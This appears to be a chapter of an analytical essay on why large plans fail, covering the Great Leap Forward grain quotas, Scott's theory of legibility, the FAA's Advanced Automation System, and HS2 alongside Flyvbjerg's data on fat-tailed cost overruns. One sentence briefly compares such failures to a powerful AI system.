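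Officials had inflated the harvest figures, so researchers estimated each province's production from its weather, soil, land area and rural population, using the relationship between these and the harvest in years outside the Great Leap. In normal years, provinces that grew more grain per person had about the same death rates as the others, but during the famine their death rates were higher. A province one standard deviation more productive than another then had a death rate about half a standard deviation higher.

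The pattern also appears across 511 counties, using the number of people of each age in the 1990 census as a rough measure of how many had died or never been born. The generations affected by the famine were smaller in counties with good growing conditions, even compared with other counties in the same province. In an ordinary famine, one would expect the reverse, because people who grow plenty of food usually eat before those who have to buy it.

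More fanatical leadership in the most productive provinces does not appear to explain the pattern. The researchers measured zeal in several ways, including participation in communal dining halls, the growth of steel production and the size of earlier political purges, and found that the more productive provinces were, if anything, slightly less zealous.

Their own explanation is that the quotas were both progressive and inflexible. They were progressive because the state tried to take everything above what a region needed to live on, so it took a larger share from places that grew more. They were inflexible because officials set them in advance from past harvests. Checking a harvest often took more than a year, so the figures behind a quota could be two or more years old.

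Meng and colleagues illustrate this with two farming regions and a city, each needing 100 tons of food to survive. Region A normally grows 250 tons and region B grows 170. One year in five, both lose 20% of their harvest. On average, A produces 240 tons and B about 163, enough to give each of the three places about 134 tons. The government therefore fixes quotas of 106 tons for A and 29 for B and sends the grain to the city. The last row of the table shows what would happen if the government could divide the actual harvest in a bad year.

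| Tons of food (rounded) | Region A | Region B | City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal harvest | 250 | 170 | 0 |
| Left to eat in a normal year | 144 | 141 | 134 |
| Bad harvest | 200 | 136 | 0 |
| Left to eat in a bad year, fixed quotas | 94 | 107 | 134 |
| Left to eat in a bad year, equal shares | 112 | 112 | 112 |

A's harvest falls by 50 tons and B's by only 34, but their quotas stay the same. A is left with less than the 100 tons it needs, although it grew far more than B. The country still has enough food for everybody, and people in the city eat as much as before.

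To estimate how many deaths this caused, the researchers used two-year-old figures to project the harvest planners would have expected in each province, then compared it with the actual harvest. Deaths rose where the actual harvest fell short of the projection. The researchers attribute between 32% and 43% of the famine deaths to inflexible quotas, depending on what else the calculation adjusts for, and call this a back-of-the-envelope figure. It includes deaths that occurred because slow information delayed relief, as well as deaths from taking too much grain in the first place.

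After the famine, China kept much the same quota system but took far less grain. The state's share of the harvest fell from a peak of almost 30% in 1960 to about 10% in 1965. Later harvests sometimes fell by 5–10% per person without causing famine, though none fell as steeply as in 1959. Taking less grain could leave villages enough to survive the government's mistakes, even though the government couldn't easily get better or faster information.

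### What Beijing knew

Fan and colleagues argue that the quota system could respond to crop losses, disputing the view that it was too rigid. When floods ruined crops in Hubei in 1954, the government cut the province's quota from 1.95 million tons to 1.5 million and also sent it 0.45 million tons of grain. It helped flooded provinces again in 1956. Provinces that lost more of their harvest normally got a bigger quota reduction, except in 1959 and 1960. Fan and colleagues conclude that the central government didn't know it needed to adjust the quotas in those years.

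The evidence comes from two flows of grain controlled by different levels of government. Beijing decided how much grain each province should send to the rest of the country. From 1958, provincial officials decided how much of the grain they had collected to return to hungry villages. In 1959 and 1960 the worst-hit provinces returned more grain to their villages, so their officials evidently knew about the shortages. But Beijing didn't systematically reduce its own demands on those provinces until 1961.

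The same pattern could have arisen if Mao had known about the deaths and accepted them. Fan and colleagues think this unlikely, because the Communist Party depended on peasants' support and because Mao eventually reversed his policies. He also seems to have distrusted what he was told. In late 1960, after hearing of mass deaths in Xinyang prefecture, he asked his bodyguards to go back to their home villages and tell him what they saw.

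A few local officials warned Beijing of grain shortages in 1959. The central government told them to find a solution themselves, and within months they reported that they had. At a party meeting at Lushan in July 1959, the defence minister Peng Dehuai criticised the false harvest figures, and Mao purged him. After that, an official who reported a bad harvest could expect to be treated as an enemy of the campaign, which is partly why the leaders lacked information.

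They had also closed off other ways of finding out. Newspapers printed only successes, and the local statistical offices answered to the same officials whose harvests they were supposed to measure. The head of the national statistics bureau advised his provincial directors to report whatever pleased their leaders and keep the true figures in case Beijing asked for them later. Private grain markets were closed, so there were no rising prices to signal a shortage in the way Hayek described.

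The disagreement about rigidity is smaller than it looks. If a harvest fell one kilogram per person below the planners' expectation, villagers would have one kilogram less to eat if quotas never adjusted, and no less if quotas adjusted completely. Meng and colleagues found a loss of about half a kilogram in ordinary years and 0.7 kilograms during the famine. By this rough measure, the system was always slow to respond and became slower during the famine, when officials were lying most.

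In 1955 the government fixed quotas for three years at a time. This gave local officials less reason to under-report their harvests, which many had done before the Leap. In 1958 the government began basing quotas on forecasts of the coming harvest, just as officials started to inflate those forecasts.

Several researchers have tried to measure how much officials' ambitions added to the death toll. In *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura* (2011), James Kung and Shuo Chen compared provinces whose leaders were full members of the party's Central Committee with provinces whose leaders were alternate members, who had more to gain from promotion. They found that alternate members took more grain, and they attributed about 16% of the famine deaths to this. The result is now doubtful. In a 2023 expression of concern, the editors of the *American Political Science Review*, which published the paper, warned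 that it may contain errors that make its core findings unreliable and reported that the original data are unavailable.

*The Emperor Strikes Back* (Kung, 2014) compared leaders who ranked just above and just below the cut-off for full membership, and who should have been similar in other ways. The difference in how much grain they took was three times as large as the difference between full and alternate members in general. This supports the idea that ambition mattered, but China had fewer than thirty provinces, so there can't have been many leaders near the cut-off. The reports of impossible harvests are stronger evidence that officials wanted to please Mao, although they don't show how many deaths this caused.

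### Harm from a plan that missed its goals

The Great Leap Forward failed by its own standard. The 1960 harvest was about a quarter smaller than the 1958 harvest, and the government had to send many of its new industrial workers back to the countryside. But the plan's failure did not protect the people who lived under it. The campaign to grow more grain failed, but the system for taking grain out of villages worked well, and people starved as a result. If the collectors had come back with only half their quotas, fewer people would have starved.

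Disobedience saved lives during the Great Leap Forward. Some provincial officials released grain to villages without telling Beijing, and peasants ate crops that legally belonged to the collective. An undertaking can be too incompetent to reach its goal but still competent enough to do enormous harm, and the same could be true of a powerful AI system. The amount of harm depends partly on whether the people subject to it can refuse or leave.

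*Seeing Like a State* (1998), by the political scientist James Scott, examines why governments' plans to improve people's lives sometimes end in disaster. Scott begins with legibility, his word for making a society simple and uniform enough for officials to see and manage it from the centre. In a village where several families share each field and half the men are called John, a tax collector has to rely on the villagers to tell him who owes what. If the state gives everyone a permanent surname and records each field as a numbered plot with one owner, a clerk who has never visited can work out the tax.

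A state's map of a village leaves out whatever its officials don't need, and problems start when the state changes the village to match the map. Scott's model case is German forestry. Foresters replaced mixed woodland with rows of a single kind of tree because these were easy to count and sell. The first crop grew well, but later ones did badly, partly because the foresters had cleared away the undergrowth and dead wood that kept the soil fertile.

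Scott thought that the worst disasters require four conditions together. The state must have simplified society or nature to administer them. Its leaders must hold what he called a high-modernist ideology, a great confidence that experts can redesign life on scientific lines. The state must be authoritarian enough to force the design on people, and civil society must be too weak to resist. China in 1958 met all four conditions. Its quota tables described villages only by their tons of grain, its leaders expected enormous gains from collective farming, its officials could punish anyone who objected, and peasants had no free press, independent union or opposition party to turn to.

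Scott's main example of forced resettlement is Tanzania, where Julius Nyerere's government moved at least five million people into planned villages between 1973 and 1976. Nyerere had first tried to persuade people to move, and he hoped that living together would give them schools, clinics and clean water. Officials often placed the new villages along roads and laid out the houses in straight lines, which made them easy to reach and inspect. But farmers had lived scattered across the land so that they could plant different crops where the soil and rain suited them. Many now had to walk a long way to their fields or farm worse land. Some officials burned the old houses so that people could not go back. The resettlement and a drought reduced food production, and the country had to import large amounts of grain. Scott considered Tanzania a mild case, partly because its state was weaker and less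 brutal than those of China or the Soviet Union and many peasants evaded its orders.

Governments often standardise things with good results. The metric system made trade easier, house numbers help ambulances find people, and vaccination programmes depend on lists of who has had which injection. Scott regarded simplification, and even a good deal of faith in experts, as ordinary parts of modern government that become deadly only when a state can impose its plans by force on people who cannot resist.

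This answers the objection, but it makes a theory best known for legibility depend heavily on coercion. Scott's cases are also a selected sample of failures, and China had successes too. Meng and colleagues report that infectious disease killed unusually few people during the famine, partly because of the government's earlier public health measures and the widespread use of DDT. Those measures came from the same authoritarian state. Scott's conditions help explain why nobody could stop the Great Leap once it had gone wrong, but the famine also required impossibly high harvest reports, high quotas and a bad harvest.

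## The Advanced Automation System for American air traffic control

In the early 1980s the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set out to replace its air traffic controllers' computers, software and workstations in one programme, the Advanced Automation System. By the time the FAA broke the programme up in 1994, it had spent about $2.6 billion and no controller was using the new workstations. Unlike officials in Mao's China, who were afraid to report bad news, auditors published warnings about the programme for years, and congressional committees held hearings on them. The old equipment stayed in service throughout, so the failure led to expense and delay rather than deaths.

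### One plan for every controller

American controllers work in three kinds of facility. Those in airport towers direct aircraft on the ground and close to the airport, those in terminal facilities handle them from there out to 20 or 30 miles, and those in en-route centres handle the rest of the flight. The FAA planned to re-equip all three and to merge more than 230 terminal facilities and en-route centres into 23. IBM and Hughes Aircraft developed competing designs from 1984, and IBM won the main contract in July 1988.

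The programme had five stages. IBM would replace the communications equipment at en-route centres, then give en-route controllers new workstations and software. Terminal controllers would get a version built from the same hardware and software, and towers would get their own. In the last stage, IBM would combine the en-route and terminal systems in the merged facilities and add software to let aircraft fly more fuel-efficient routes.

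Most of the later work depended on the en-route workstations, so a delay there held up the rest. The plan therefore only looks like the method of Simon's watchmaker Hora, who built his watches from stable units. Airlines would also get most of their benefits only at the end.

### The rising estimate

Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), followed the programme from the mid-1980s. GAO's *FAA's Advanced Automation System* (1986) gives the 1986 figure below. Mead's testimony, *Air Traffic Control* (1993), gives those for 1983, 1988 and March 1993, and Li's testimony, *Advanced Automation System* (1994), gives the last two figures.

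| Date of estimate | Total cost | Expected completion |
|---|---|---|
| 1983 | $2.5 billion | 1996 |
| 1986 | $3.2 billion | – |
| 1988 | $4.8 billion | 1998 |
| March 1993 | $5.1 billion | 2002 |
| Late 1993 | $5.9 billion | – |
| March 1994 (FAA task force) | $6.5–7.3 billion | – |

Inflation can explain only part of the increase in the estimated cost, because American consumer prices rose by about half between 1983 and 1994. The estimates left out the cost of keeping the old equipment going. By 1993 the FAA had spent about $515 million on stopgap projects and expected to need another $200 million.

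The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Advance Automation System* (1998) estimates that about $1.5 billion of the $2.6 billion was wasted. The figure is rough because the FAA never properly studied what it had recovered, so the auditors had to rely on its managers' judgement. The losses were largest in the most monolithic parts of the programme. The FAA kept all of the communications equipment, which cost $95 million, because it worked without the later stages, but it salvaged only about 5% of the $397 million spent on the terminal system.

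### How changes became delays

The FAA set many demanding requirements in the 1988 contract, including delivery dates and support for 210 workstations running at once. It also wanted key systems to work 99.99999% of the time, which allowed about three seconds of downtime a year. If restarting after a crash took 30 seconds, the system could crash only once in ten years, and no test lasting a few months could confirm that it was that reliable.

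IBM tried to meet this standard with software that would monitor itself and recover from failures without losing data. The software also had to carry out hundreds of functions within seconds, because old data about a moving aircraft are useless. The design became very complicated, which illustrates Perrow's point that safeguards add complexity. After 1994 the FAA allowed the successor systems five minutes of downtime a year, about a hundred times as much as the original standard.

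Other requirements kept changing. Between July 1988 and June 1994 the FAA modified the contract more than 300 times, to change prices and funding as well as the design. Its managers asked controllers and technicians what they needed from the system, then tried to provide it. This was a sensible way to gather local knowledge, but the FAA did it after agreeing a price and a timetable. FAA officials told the Office of Inspector General that the agency gave little thought to how each change would affect the price or the timetable.

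A flight strip is a slip of paper showing an aircraft's route, altitude and clearances, which the controller marks by hand to record changes and coordinate with colleagues. The FAA wanted an electronic version, but a dispute over its format lasted for years. If controllers asked for a way to flag an unusual strip, programmers would have to change the display, the message that carries the flag to a neighbouring workstation, and the backup that preserves it after a computer crash. Testers would then have to check all of these again, including functions that had worked before.

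The FAA also abandoned most of its plan to merge facilities. It now expected to keep about 200 of them, so the terminal system had to work on its own instead of being a step towards a combined one. Li put the cost of that redesign at about $100 million, and the cost of other changes to the en-route software at another $100 million. By 1994 programmers had added, changed or deleted about as much en-route code as the whole program contained.

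The FAA had poor measures of progress. IBM wrote and tested the software in increments called builds. In the summer of 1992, the FAA and IBM reported good progress because IBM was working on the last build, even though much of the code for the hardest functions was still unwritten and untested. The FAA office that monitored software development had only three staff positions, and the FAA added two after outside reviewers recommended a total of six to eight.

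In February 1993, IBM could run only 56 workstations together, and only for short periods. That was about a quarter of the full 210, but it covered only 7% of the possible pairs of workstations (1,540 of 21,945). Not every pair exchanges data directly, but faults can also involve three or more machines. IBM later ran 62 consoles for 49 hours, well beyond the 25 hours that an informal checkpoint required. But in March 1994 it still had almost 2,100 open software trouble reports, including about 800 that it considered urgent or important for testing. Formal testing was due to begin only that June, nearly six years after IBM won the contract.

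The FAA had early warnings. According to GAO's *Air Traffic Control* (1990), a joint task force of the FAA and the contractor reported a delay of at least ten months after only eight months of work. The FAA postponed the en-route workstations by 19 months in 1990 and by another 14 in 1992, but kept the basic plan. Late testing therefore explains why the FAA misjudged how much work remained, but not why it carried on after learning that the project was in trouble.

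The FAA would also have had to switch from the old system to the new one without stopping traffic. Kahne and Frolow (1996), in *Air traffic management*, point out that air traffic control must run continuously, so nobody can shut down one system and then start another. Even a trial at one centre would involve real aircraft, and that centre would have to exchange information with neighbouring centres using the old equipment. By April 1994 the FAA hadn't decided how to keep the new system available during software upgrades or while the system rebuilt its database after a failure. Proposed solutions would have cost about $350 million.

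### Brooks's law in numbers

Lack of money was not the main problem. By 1994, Congress had provided about $2.6 billion of the $2.9 billion requested, and it withheld some of the rest because the software wasn't ready. Brooks's law, that adding people to a late software project makes it later, helps explain why more money might not have prevented the delays.

Suppose ten programmers have 40 person-months of work left and three months until their deadline. Without help they will finish in four months, one month late. Their manager hires ten more people, who produce nothing for the first two months and each take up half of one experienced colleague's time. The team therefore does five person-months of work a month, and after two months 30 person-months remain.

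The newcomers then become fully productive, but twenty people form 190 pairs, 145 more than before. If each extra pair uses one working day a month on coordination, and a month has 20 working days, the team loses the equivalent of 7.25 people. The other 12.75 need about 2.35 months to finish. The project now takes 4.35 months instead of four, and the manager pays for 87 person-months of work instead of 40.

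The law doesn't always hold. With 200 person-months of work left, the same hiring would shorten the project from 20 months to about 17. On these assumptions, hiring saves time only if more than about 56 person-months of work remain. The manager therefore has to hire at least five and a half months before the team would otherwise have finished, and by final testing it is too late.

Auditors blamed the Advanced Automation System's delays on an overambitious plan, weak oversight and requirements that the FAA couldn't settle. The Office of Inspector General added that the original contract had described the work badly. The auditors did not find that IBM had made the system later by hiring programmers. More staff could have helped with oversight, since the FAA had so few people checking the software, but extra programmers would still have been writing code for requirements that might change the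 next month.

### Bar-Yam's case for evolution

Bar-Yam (2003), in *When systems engineering fails*, argues that engineers should use conventional planning only for projects that aren't too complex. He thinks they should let more complex systems evolve while people use them. Several teams would build rival versions of a component, controllers would try them in real work, and the versions that did well would spread.

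In *Making Things Work* (2004), the complex systems researcher Yaneer Bar-Yam explains how air traffic control could be changed safely. He thinks the main obstacle is a "safety veto", meaning that nobody can change what controllers do without endangering passengers. His solution is based on how controllers already train. A trainee directs real aircraft while a supervisor sits alongside and can override any mistake. The FAA could likewise pair a workstation that has one new feature with a conventional one, put an experienced controller at each, and let the controller at the conventional workstation override the other.

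Bar-Yam's example is the sweeping line on an old radar screen, which might help a controller stay alert even though it looks obsolete. Colour could draw attention to the wrong things, though it might seem an obvious improvement. The FAA had struggled to settle the colours of its displays on paper. Bar-Yam would instead have controllers try several versions by day and night, in bad weather and in heavy traffic, and managers would count near misses to see which versions were safer. Old equipment would stay until controllers had little use for it.

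This method uses local knowledge before the FAA commits to a design, and it avoids a single huge switch-over. But it requires loosely coupled parts. Bar-Yam recommends small parts because closely linked ones are harder to change, but some parts of air traffic control must be shared. Two centres that hand aircraft to each other need to agree on what their messages mean. A database serving 200 workstations is also harder to try out at one desk than a new screen.

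Pairing controllers would also be expensive. Bar-Yam replies that the old approach had already wasted $3–6 billion, but that figure is two to four times the loss the inspector general estimated in 1998. The FAA doesn't have spare controllers to pair, either. In February 2026 it was about 3,500 short of its target, according to CNA's *FAA says air traffic control overhaul management contract worth $1.5 billion*, and many controllers were working six-day weeks.

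Bar-Yam says that the safety veto eventually derailed the Advanced Automation System. The audits don't support this as the main cause, since IBM was still struggling to make the workstations run together when the FAA restructured the programme. But the need to run without interruption helped make the software design difficult, so safety requirements may have indirectly caused much of the trouble.

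His broader claim that the programme was too complex is better supported. In 1993 the FAA had its programme director report directly to the head of the agency and sent a team to work at IBM, while the chief executive of IBM's federal systems company took charge of the project. A year later the FAA's own task force still expected another 20 months' delay. A year is a short time in which to judge new management, but the FAA then made its plans more achievable mainly by reducing what it asked for.

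### Smaller replacements after 1994

In June 1994 the FAA cancelled the terminal system and the final combined stage. It scaled the en-route workstations back to a simpler project, the Display System Replacement, which reused about 40% of the software already written. It relaxed or dropped six requirements and used more commercial products. In 1996 it hired Raytheon to build a separate terminal system.

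Breaking up the programme let the FAA recover some of the work, but modernisation has remained slow with smaller projects. In 2003 the FAA began NextGen, a collection of programmes that cost about $15 billion. Reuters' *US Air Traffic Control System Overhaul Struggling* (2025) reports that NextGen was late, over budget and less ambitious than planned, and had delivered only about 16% of its expected benefits by the end of 2024. GAO found that projects to modernise some critical systems were at least six years from completion, and a few were 10 to 13 years from it.

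This is evidence that dividing a programme into smaller projects isn't enough. It is weaker evidence against Bar-Yam's proposal, because he wanted rival versions to compete in use, whereas the FAA ordered one replacement at a time. The FAA also had more ordinary problems. An earlier GAO review of its programmes found that none of the cost estimates it examined had been independently checked and that most programmes didn't follow the majority of good scheduling practices.

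The delays have left controllers with old equipment. GAO's *Air Traffic Control Systems* (2026) notes that in 2024 the FAA considered 51 of its 138 air traffic control systems unsustainable and another 54 potentially so. Slow replacement avoids some of the risks of a large switch-over, but the risk that the old equipment will fail before it is replaced grows over time.

### The replacement that began in 2025

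In May 2025 the Transportation Secretary, Sean Duffy, announced another large replacement programme, the Brand New Air Traffic Control System. Congress provided $12.5 billion that July. In December the FAA's *Brand New Air Traffic Control System (BNATCS) Fact Sheet* (2025) gave the end of 2028 as the target for the new system, but by September 2026 that deadline applied only to phase 1, which includes communications, radar, weather and training equipment. Phase 2, which would replace the software that tracks aircraft and manages traffic, has no start or completion date. The FAA says it needs about $10.2 billion for phase 2, not counting buildings.

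The programme's integrator is Peraton, a national security contractor with a $1.5 billion contract to manage the work. Its fees depend partly on schedule, quality and cost. This addresses a weakness of the Advanced Automation System, where the FAA spent more than 80% of the contract money under arrangements that reimbursed the contractor's costs. But in August, eight months after Peraton won the contract, Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Reportedly Frustrated With ATC Overhaul Contractor* that officials were considering giving it a smaller role.

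Much of phase 1 is far less monolithic than the 1980s plan, because a new cable or radio can be useful before the next one arrives. By May 2026 the FAA had replaced 2,560 of 5,170 old copper connections. FedScoop's *FAA tech teams to partner with AI vendors on customized ATC software* (2026) reports that by April the FAA had converted about 270 radio sites and moved 17 towers to electronic flight strips, the feature whose design had caused much trouble in the en-route workstations.

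Radar installation is further behind. In February the FAA planned to install 612 radars by June 2028. By September it had completed 1.6% of the installations and expected to finish in September 2028, according to Aviation Week's *FAA Radar System Upgrade Schedule Slips Two Months*. The causes of the delay included supply problems, tariffs and damaged units, which are easier to understand than a fault that appears only when hundreds of workstations run together.

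Phase 1 still has a coordination problem. GAO found that the FAA had 11,389 project schedules and no master schedule connecting them. Teams had therefore planned work at the same sites, generally without arranging it to limit disruption for controllers. A cable and a radar may be technically independent, but their installers can need the same room on the same day. The FAA said it planned to fix the coordination problem but gave no date.

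The FAA also has no reliable estimate of the full cost. Officials gave GAO rough figures for phase 1 but couldn't produce the analysis behind them. Those figures left out government costs, most of the operating costs and all of phase 2. The Department of Transportation partly agreed with GAO's recommendations to produce a proper estimate and a master schedule.

Phase 2 is closest to what the FAA attempted in the 1980s, and most of its risks are still ahead. The FAA has already hired Air Space Intelligence to supply software for its national command centre (Graham, 2026, *FAA awards software and AI contract as part of air traffic control modernization*). It also wants a single automation platform and custom AI software to plan schedules and traffic flow, but it says no such products exist on the market. A common platform could make training and upgrades easier, but it would bring back much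 of the coupling that phase 1 avoids, and the FAA would again have to replace controllers' main software while aircraft are in the air.

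## High Speed 2 and the record of large construction projects

High Speed 2 (HS2) is a railway that the British government is building between London and Birmingham. The state-owned company HS2 Ltd manages the work, and the Department for Transport pays for it. HS2's cost estimates have risen repeatedly, as the Advanced Automation System's did, even though most of the work so far has been digging and pouring concrete, which engineers understand far better than they understood the FAA's software. Researchers have collected records from thousands of other construction projects, so we can check whether HS2 is unusual.

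### The rising estimate

The original plan included branches to Manchester and Leeds. LBC's *HS2 could cost more than £100bn and may not open until 2039* reports that the first estimate for the whole network was £32.7 billion in 2011 prices, and that trains were due to start running in 2026.

The table covers only the section from London to Birmingham. The costs up to 2024 come from Stewart's *Major Transport Projects Governance and Assurance Review* (2025), which examined the project at the Transport Secretary's request. The 2026 cost comes from *HS2 6-monthly report to Parliament* (2026) by Alexander, the current Transport Secretary, and the opening dates come from the National Audit Office's *High Speed Two reset* (2026).

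| Date of estimate | Cost | Price level | Full line opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | £22 billion | 2011 | – |
| 2020 | £35–45 billion | 2019 | 2031–2036 |
| November 2023 (Department for Transport) | £45–54 billion | 2019 | – |
| June 2024 (HS2 Ltd) | £54–66 billion | 2019 | – |
| May 2026 | £70.9–82.2 billion | 2019 | 2040–2043 |

The Department for Transport called the June 2024 range unreliable, but two years later it announced a higher one. Ministers usually quote the latest range as £87.7–102.7 billion, which adds cash already spent to the cost of future work at 2025 prices. The first trains should run between Birmingham and Old Oak Common, in west London, between May 2036 and October 2039.

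A cost overrun is the actual cost minus the estimate, as a percentage of the estimate, adjusted for inflation. Since 2020, the low end of the range has risen by 103% and the high end by 83%.

The cost increase since 2020 is £48.6 billion, from the approved budget of £44.6 billion to HS2 Ltd's current target of £93.2 billion. HS2 Ltd attributes 34% of it to inflation, 32% to underestimation, 23% to inefficient work and 11% to "scope change", which here means necessary work that the original plan left out. The National Audit Office did not audit this breakdown.

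Underestimated and forgotten work comes to about £21 billion, most of which this railway would have cost however well HS2 Ltd managed it. The £11 billion for inefficient work is closer to wasted money.

### Building before the design was ready

The government put a bill authorising the railway before Parliament in 2013, when the design was about 4% complete. Ministers wanted the best and fastest railway in the world, and the business case called for a straight route with up to 17 trains an hour, running faster than 320 km/h. That ruled out copying High Speed 1, the existing line from London to the Channel Tunnel. Stewart found that once the bill was in Parliament, engineers had no chance to revise the speed, route and cost together until they reached an affordable design.

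The government approved construction in 2020, when designs were unfinished and many local permissions were missing. HS2 needed more than 8,000 consents. The timetable allowed 56 days for each, but some took over a year. One late consent can delay a lot of other work. At the Calvert cutting in Buckinghamshire, for example, contractors had to build the bridges over the railway before they could finish digging underneath them (BDC Magazine, *HS2 finishes two-mile-long Bucks railway cutting in record year for earthworks*, 2026). If one bridge waits a year for approval, the diggers may have to leave and come back.

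By March 2025 the project should have been three-quarters complete, but HS2 Ltd estimated that it was about a third complete. Construction Enquirer's *Mark Wild radical reset plan to rescue HS2* reports that the schedule allowed 14 months for testing, the last stage, but HS2 Ltd's new chief executive, Mark Wild, thought 36 months more likely.

A witness told a House of Commons committee that two-thirds of High Speed 2's cost increase came from starting too early. That is all of the increase apart from inflation, which is probably too much to blame on one decision. If the government had waited for a finished design, it would have discovered some of the missing work sooner but still have had to pay for it.

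Stewart heard several reasons for the hurry. Politicians wanted to keep up momentum, managers believed that delay would raise costs, and people feared that a paused project might be cancelled.

Changes of scope added to HS2's problems. Landowners and residents can petition Parliament for changes to a railway bill, and the cost of dealing with such issues rose from an estimated £245 million to about £1.2 billion. In 2023 the government cancelled everything beyond Birmingham, two years after HS2 Ltd ordered its trains. HS2 trains will now continue north on existing track, where the platforms are too short for two 200-metre units joined together, and a single unit would carry fewer passengers than the trains it replaces.

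In May 2026 ministers cut HS2's top speed from 360 km/h to 320 km/h. HS2 Ltd expects this to save £1–2.5 billion, mostly on testing, but also expects slower journeys to reduce the line's benefits by about £1.3 billion. Engineers will still finish the bridges and earthworks to the 360 km/h specification because that work is already under way. The route could change again. Vickers (2026), in *Inside The Government's Plan To Restore HS2's Birmingham-Manchester Link*, reports on plans by Andy Burnham's new government to restore the line from Birmingham to Manchester.

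### Who pays for mistakes

Contractors usually accept responsibility for overruns only if they can estimate how large the overruns might be. Wild told a House of Commons committee that HS2's contractors couldn't do this because the designs weren't far enough along, so the state kept virtually all the risk. The contracts offered bonuses, but more of the money depended on speed than on cost. Costs rose so quickly that the contractors soon lost any chance of a bonus for saving money, and from then on they earned more as they spent more.

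This resembles the soft budget constraint in Soviet factories, although the contractors here are private firms. HS2 Ltd was also slow to check their bills: in March 2025 it was on average 21 months behind, with close to £5 billion of costs left to verify. In 2024 it tried to move some of the risk to the contractors, but they refused. By December 2026 two major contractors had agreed new terms.

Private investment doesn't necessarily solve this problem. The Public Accounts Committee's *Sizewell C* (2026) examines a nuclear power station with private shareholders. If construction costs reach the top of the official range, consumers could pay £9.8 billion more while the station is being built, and the private investors would put in an extra £30 million.

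By the end of March 2026 the government had spent about £44 billion on the London–Birmingham railway, and no part of it was open to passengers. The official case for finishing the line had nevertheless improved. In 2020 the Department for Transport expected £1.20 of benefits for every £1 of cost. It now says the figure would have been 30–40p if it had known the true cost, but it estimates £1.50 to £6.40 for the decision to continue.

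The department ignores money already spent and subtracts the cost of cancelling from the cost of finishing. Finishing will cost another £47–62 billion. HS2 Ltd estimates that cancelling would cost £33–58 billion, since it would have to compensate contractors and make hundreds of sites safe. Suppose finishing costs £55 billion and cancelling costs £45 billion. Finishing then costs only £10 billion more than cancelling, so £20 billion of benefits gives a benefit-cost ratio of two.

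This is a sensible way to decide what to do next, though the cancellation figure is very uncertain. It also means that a project that was not worth starting can be worth finishing a few years later, which gives supporters of a railway a reason to begin construction early.

### How often projects go to plan

Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish planning researcher, has collected the results of large projects for decades. *How Big Things Get Done* (Flyvbjerg and Gardner, 2023) uses a database of more than 16,000 projects, from dams to computer systems. About 48% of them kept to their budget. Only 8.5% kept to both budget and schedule, and only 0.5% also delivered the benefits their planners had promised.

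Flyvbjerg had earlier given a lower success rate. In *What You Should Know About Megaprojects and Why* (2014), he wrote that roughly one megaproject in ten was on budget, one in ten was on schedule and one in ten delivered its benefits. Multiplying the three gives an overall success rate of one in a thousand.

That multiplication is valid only if the three results are independent, and they probably aren't. A late project has to pay staff and hire cranes for longer, so it is also more likely to exceed its budget. If the same tenth of projects had met all three targets, the success rate would have been one in ten. The later figure of five in a thousand comes from counting projects, which is a better method than multiplying rates, though the database isn't limited to megaprojects.

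Even the better figure measures only how rarely plans are accurate, and many of the projects that missed a target were still worth building.

### Fat tails

Average overruns can be misleading because a few projects go so badly wrong that they dominate the average. A distribution with extreme results this common is said to have a fat tail. Wealth has a fat tail, since one billionaire in a crowd of a thousand can hold more than the other 999 people combined. Adult height does not, because the tallest person in the crowd barely changes the average.

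IT projects are the clearest case in Flyvbjerg's data of a minority of projects accounting for the entire mean cost overrun. The mean overrun is 73%, but 18% of IT projects overrun by more than 50%, and those overrun by 447% on average. These projects add 0.18 × 447, or about 80 percentage points, to the mean, so the other 82% must have come in about 9% under budget on average.

A power law is one way to describe such a tail. If X is the overrun of a project in the tail and m is the point where the tail begins, then for any larger overrun x,

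P(X > x) = (m/x)^α

The exponent α determines how quickly large overruns become rare. When α is 2, doubling x cuts the probability to a quarter. When α is 1, it cuts it only to a half. The mean of the tail is

αm/(α − 1), if α is greater than 1

and it is infinite if α is 1 or less. With a tail that starts at 50%, the mean is 100% when α is 2, 150% when α is 1.5 and 550% when α is 1.1.

When α is exactly 1, overruns between 100% and 200% are half as common as those between 50% and 100% but twice as large, so both ranges add the same amount to the mean (about 35 points). The range from 200% to 400% adds another 35, as does each further doubling, so the mean is infinite. No real project can cost an infinite amount, because eventually the money runs out or someone cancels it. In practice, an infinite mean implies that the average overrun of past projects never converges on a stable value, however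 many projects we collect.

*The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (2022), by Flyvbjerg and colleagues, examined 5,392 IT projects and found that a power law fitted the tail of their cost overruns. As a rough illustration, an average of 447% in a tail starting at 50% implies that α is about 1.13. With that α, only about one IT project in 75 would overrun by more than 500%, but those projects would contribute about 60 of the 80 points. A department that had completed twenty IT projects would have roughly a three in four chance of never having seen one. Its managers might correctly believe that their projects usually go fairly well, but they could learn little from their experience about the risk of such a large overrun.

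### Why solar farms do better than reactors

Results vary greatly with the kind of project. These are some of the figures from *How Big Things Get Done*, with the tail's contribution calculated from them.

| Project type | Mean overrun | Share over 50% | Mean overrun of that share | Points the tail adds to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympic Games | 157% | 76% | 200% | 152 |
| Nuclear power | 120% | 55% | 204% | 112 |
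| Hydroelectric dams | 75% | 37% | 186% | 69 |
| IT | 73% | 18% | 447% | 80 |
| Rail | 39% | 28% | 116% | 32 |
| Roads | 16% | 11% | 102% | 11 |
| Wind power | 13% | 7% | 97% | 7 |
| Solar power | 1% | 2% | 50% | 1 |

HS2's cost overrun is much larger than the railway average but similar to those of the rail projects with the largest overruns. An overrun of 116%, the average for that group, would have raised the 2020 estimate of £35 billion to about £76 billion, near the middle of the latest range of cost estimates.

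Flyvbjerg thinks solar and wind projects do well because they are modular. A solar farm consists of thousands of nearly identical panels made in a factory. If a panel is faulty, the builders can replace it without touching the others. If the money runs out halfway, the finished half still produces electricity. A nuclear power station produces nothing until its reactor, cooling system and safety equipment all work together.

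Repetition also lets people learn. For many manufactured goods, cost falls by a roughly constant fraction each time total production doubles. If the fraction is 20%, which is close to the historical figure for solar panels, ten doublings, from one unit to 1,024, cut the cost to 0.8^10, or about 11% of what it was. A solar panel factory can make that many panels in a morning, but the world has only a few hundred nuclear reactors.

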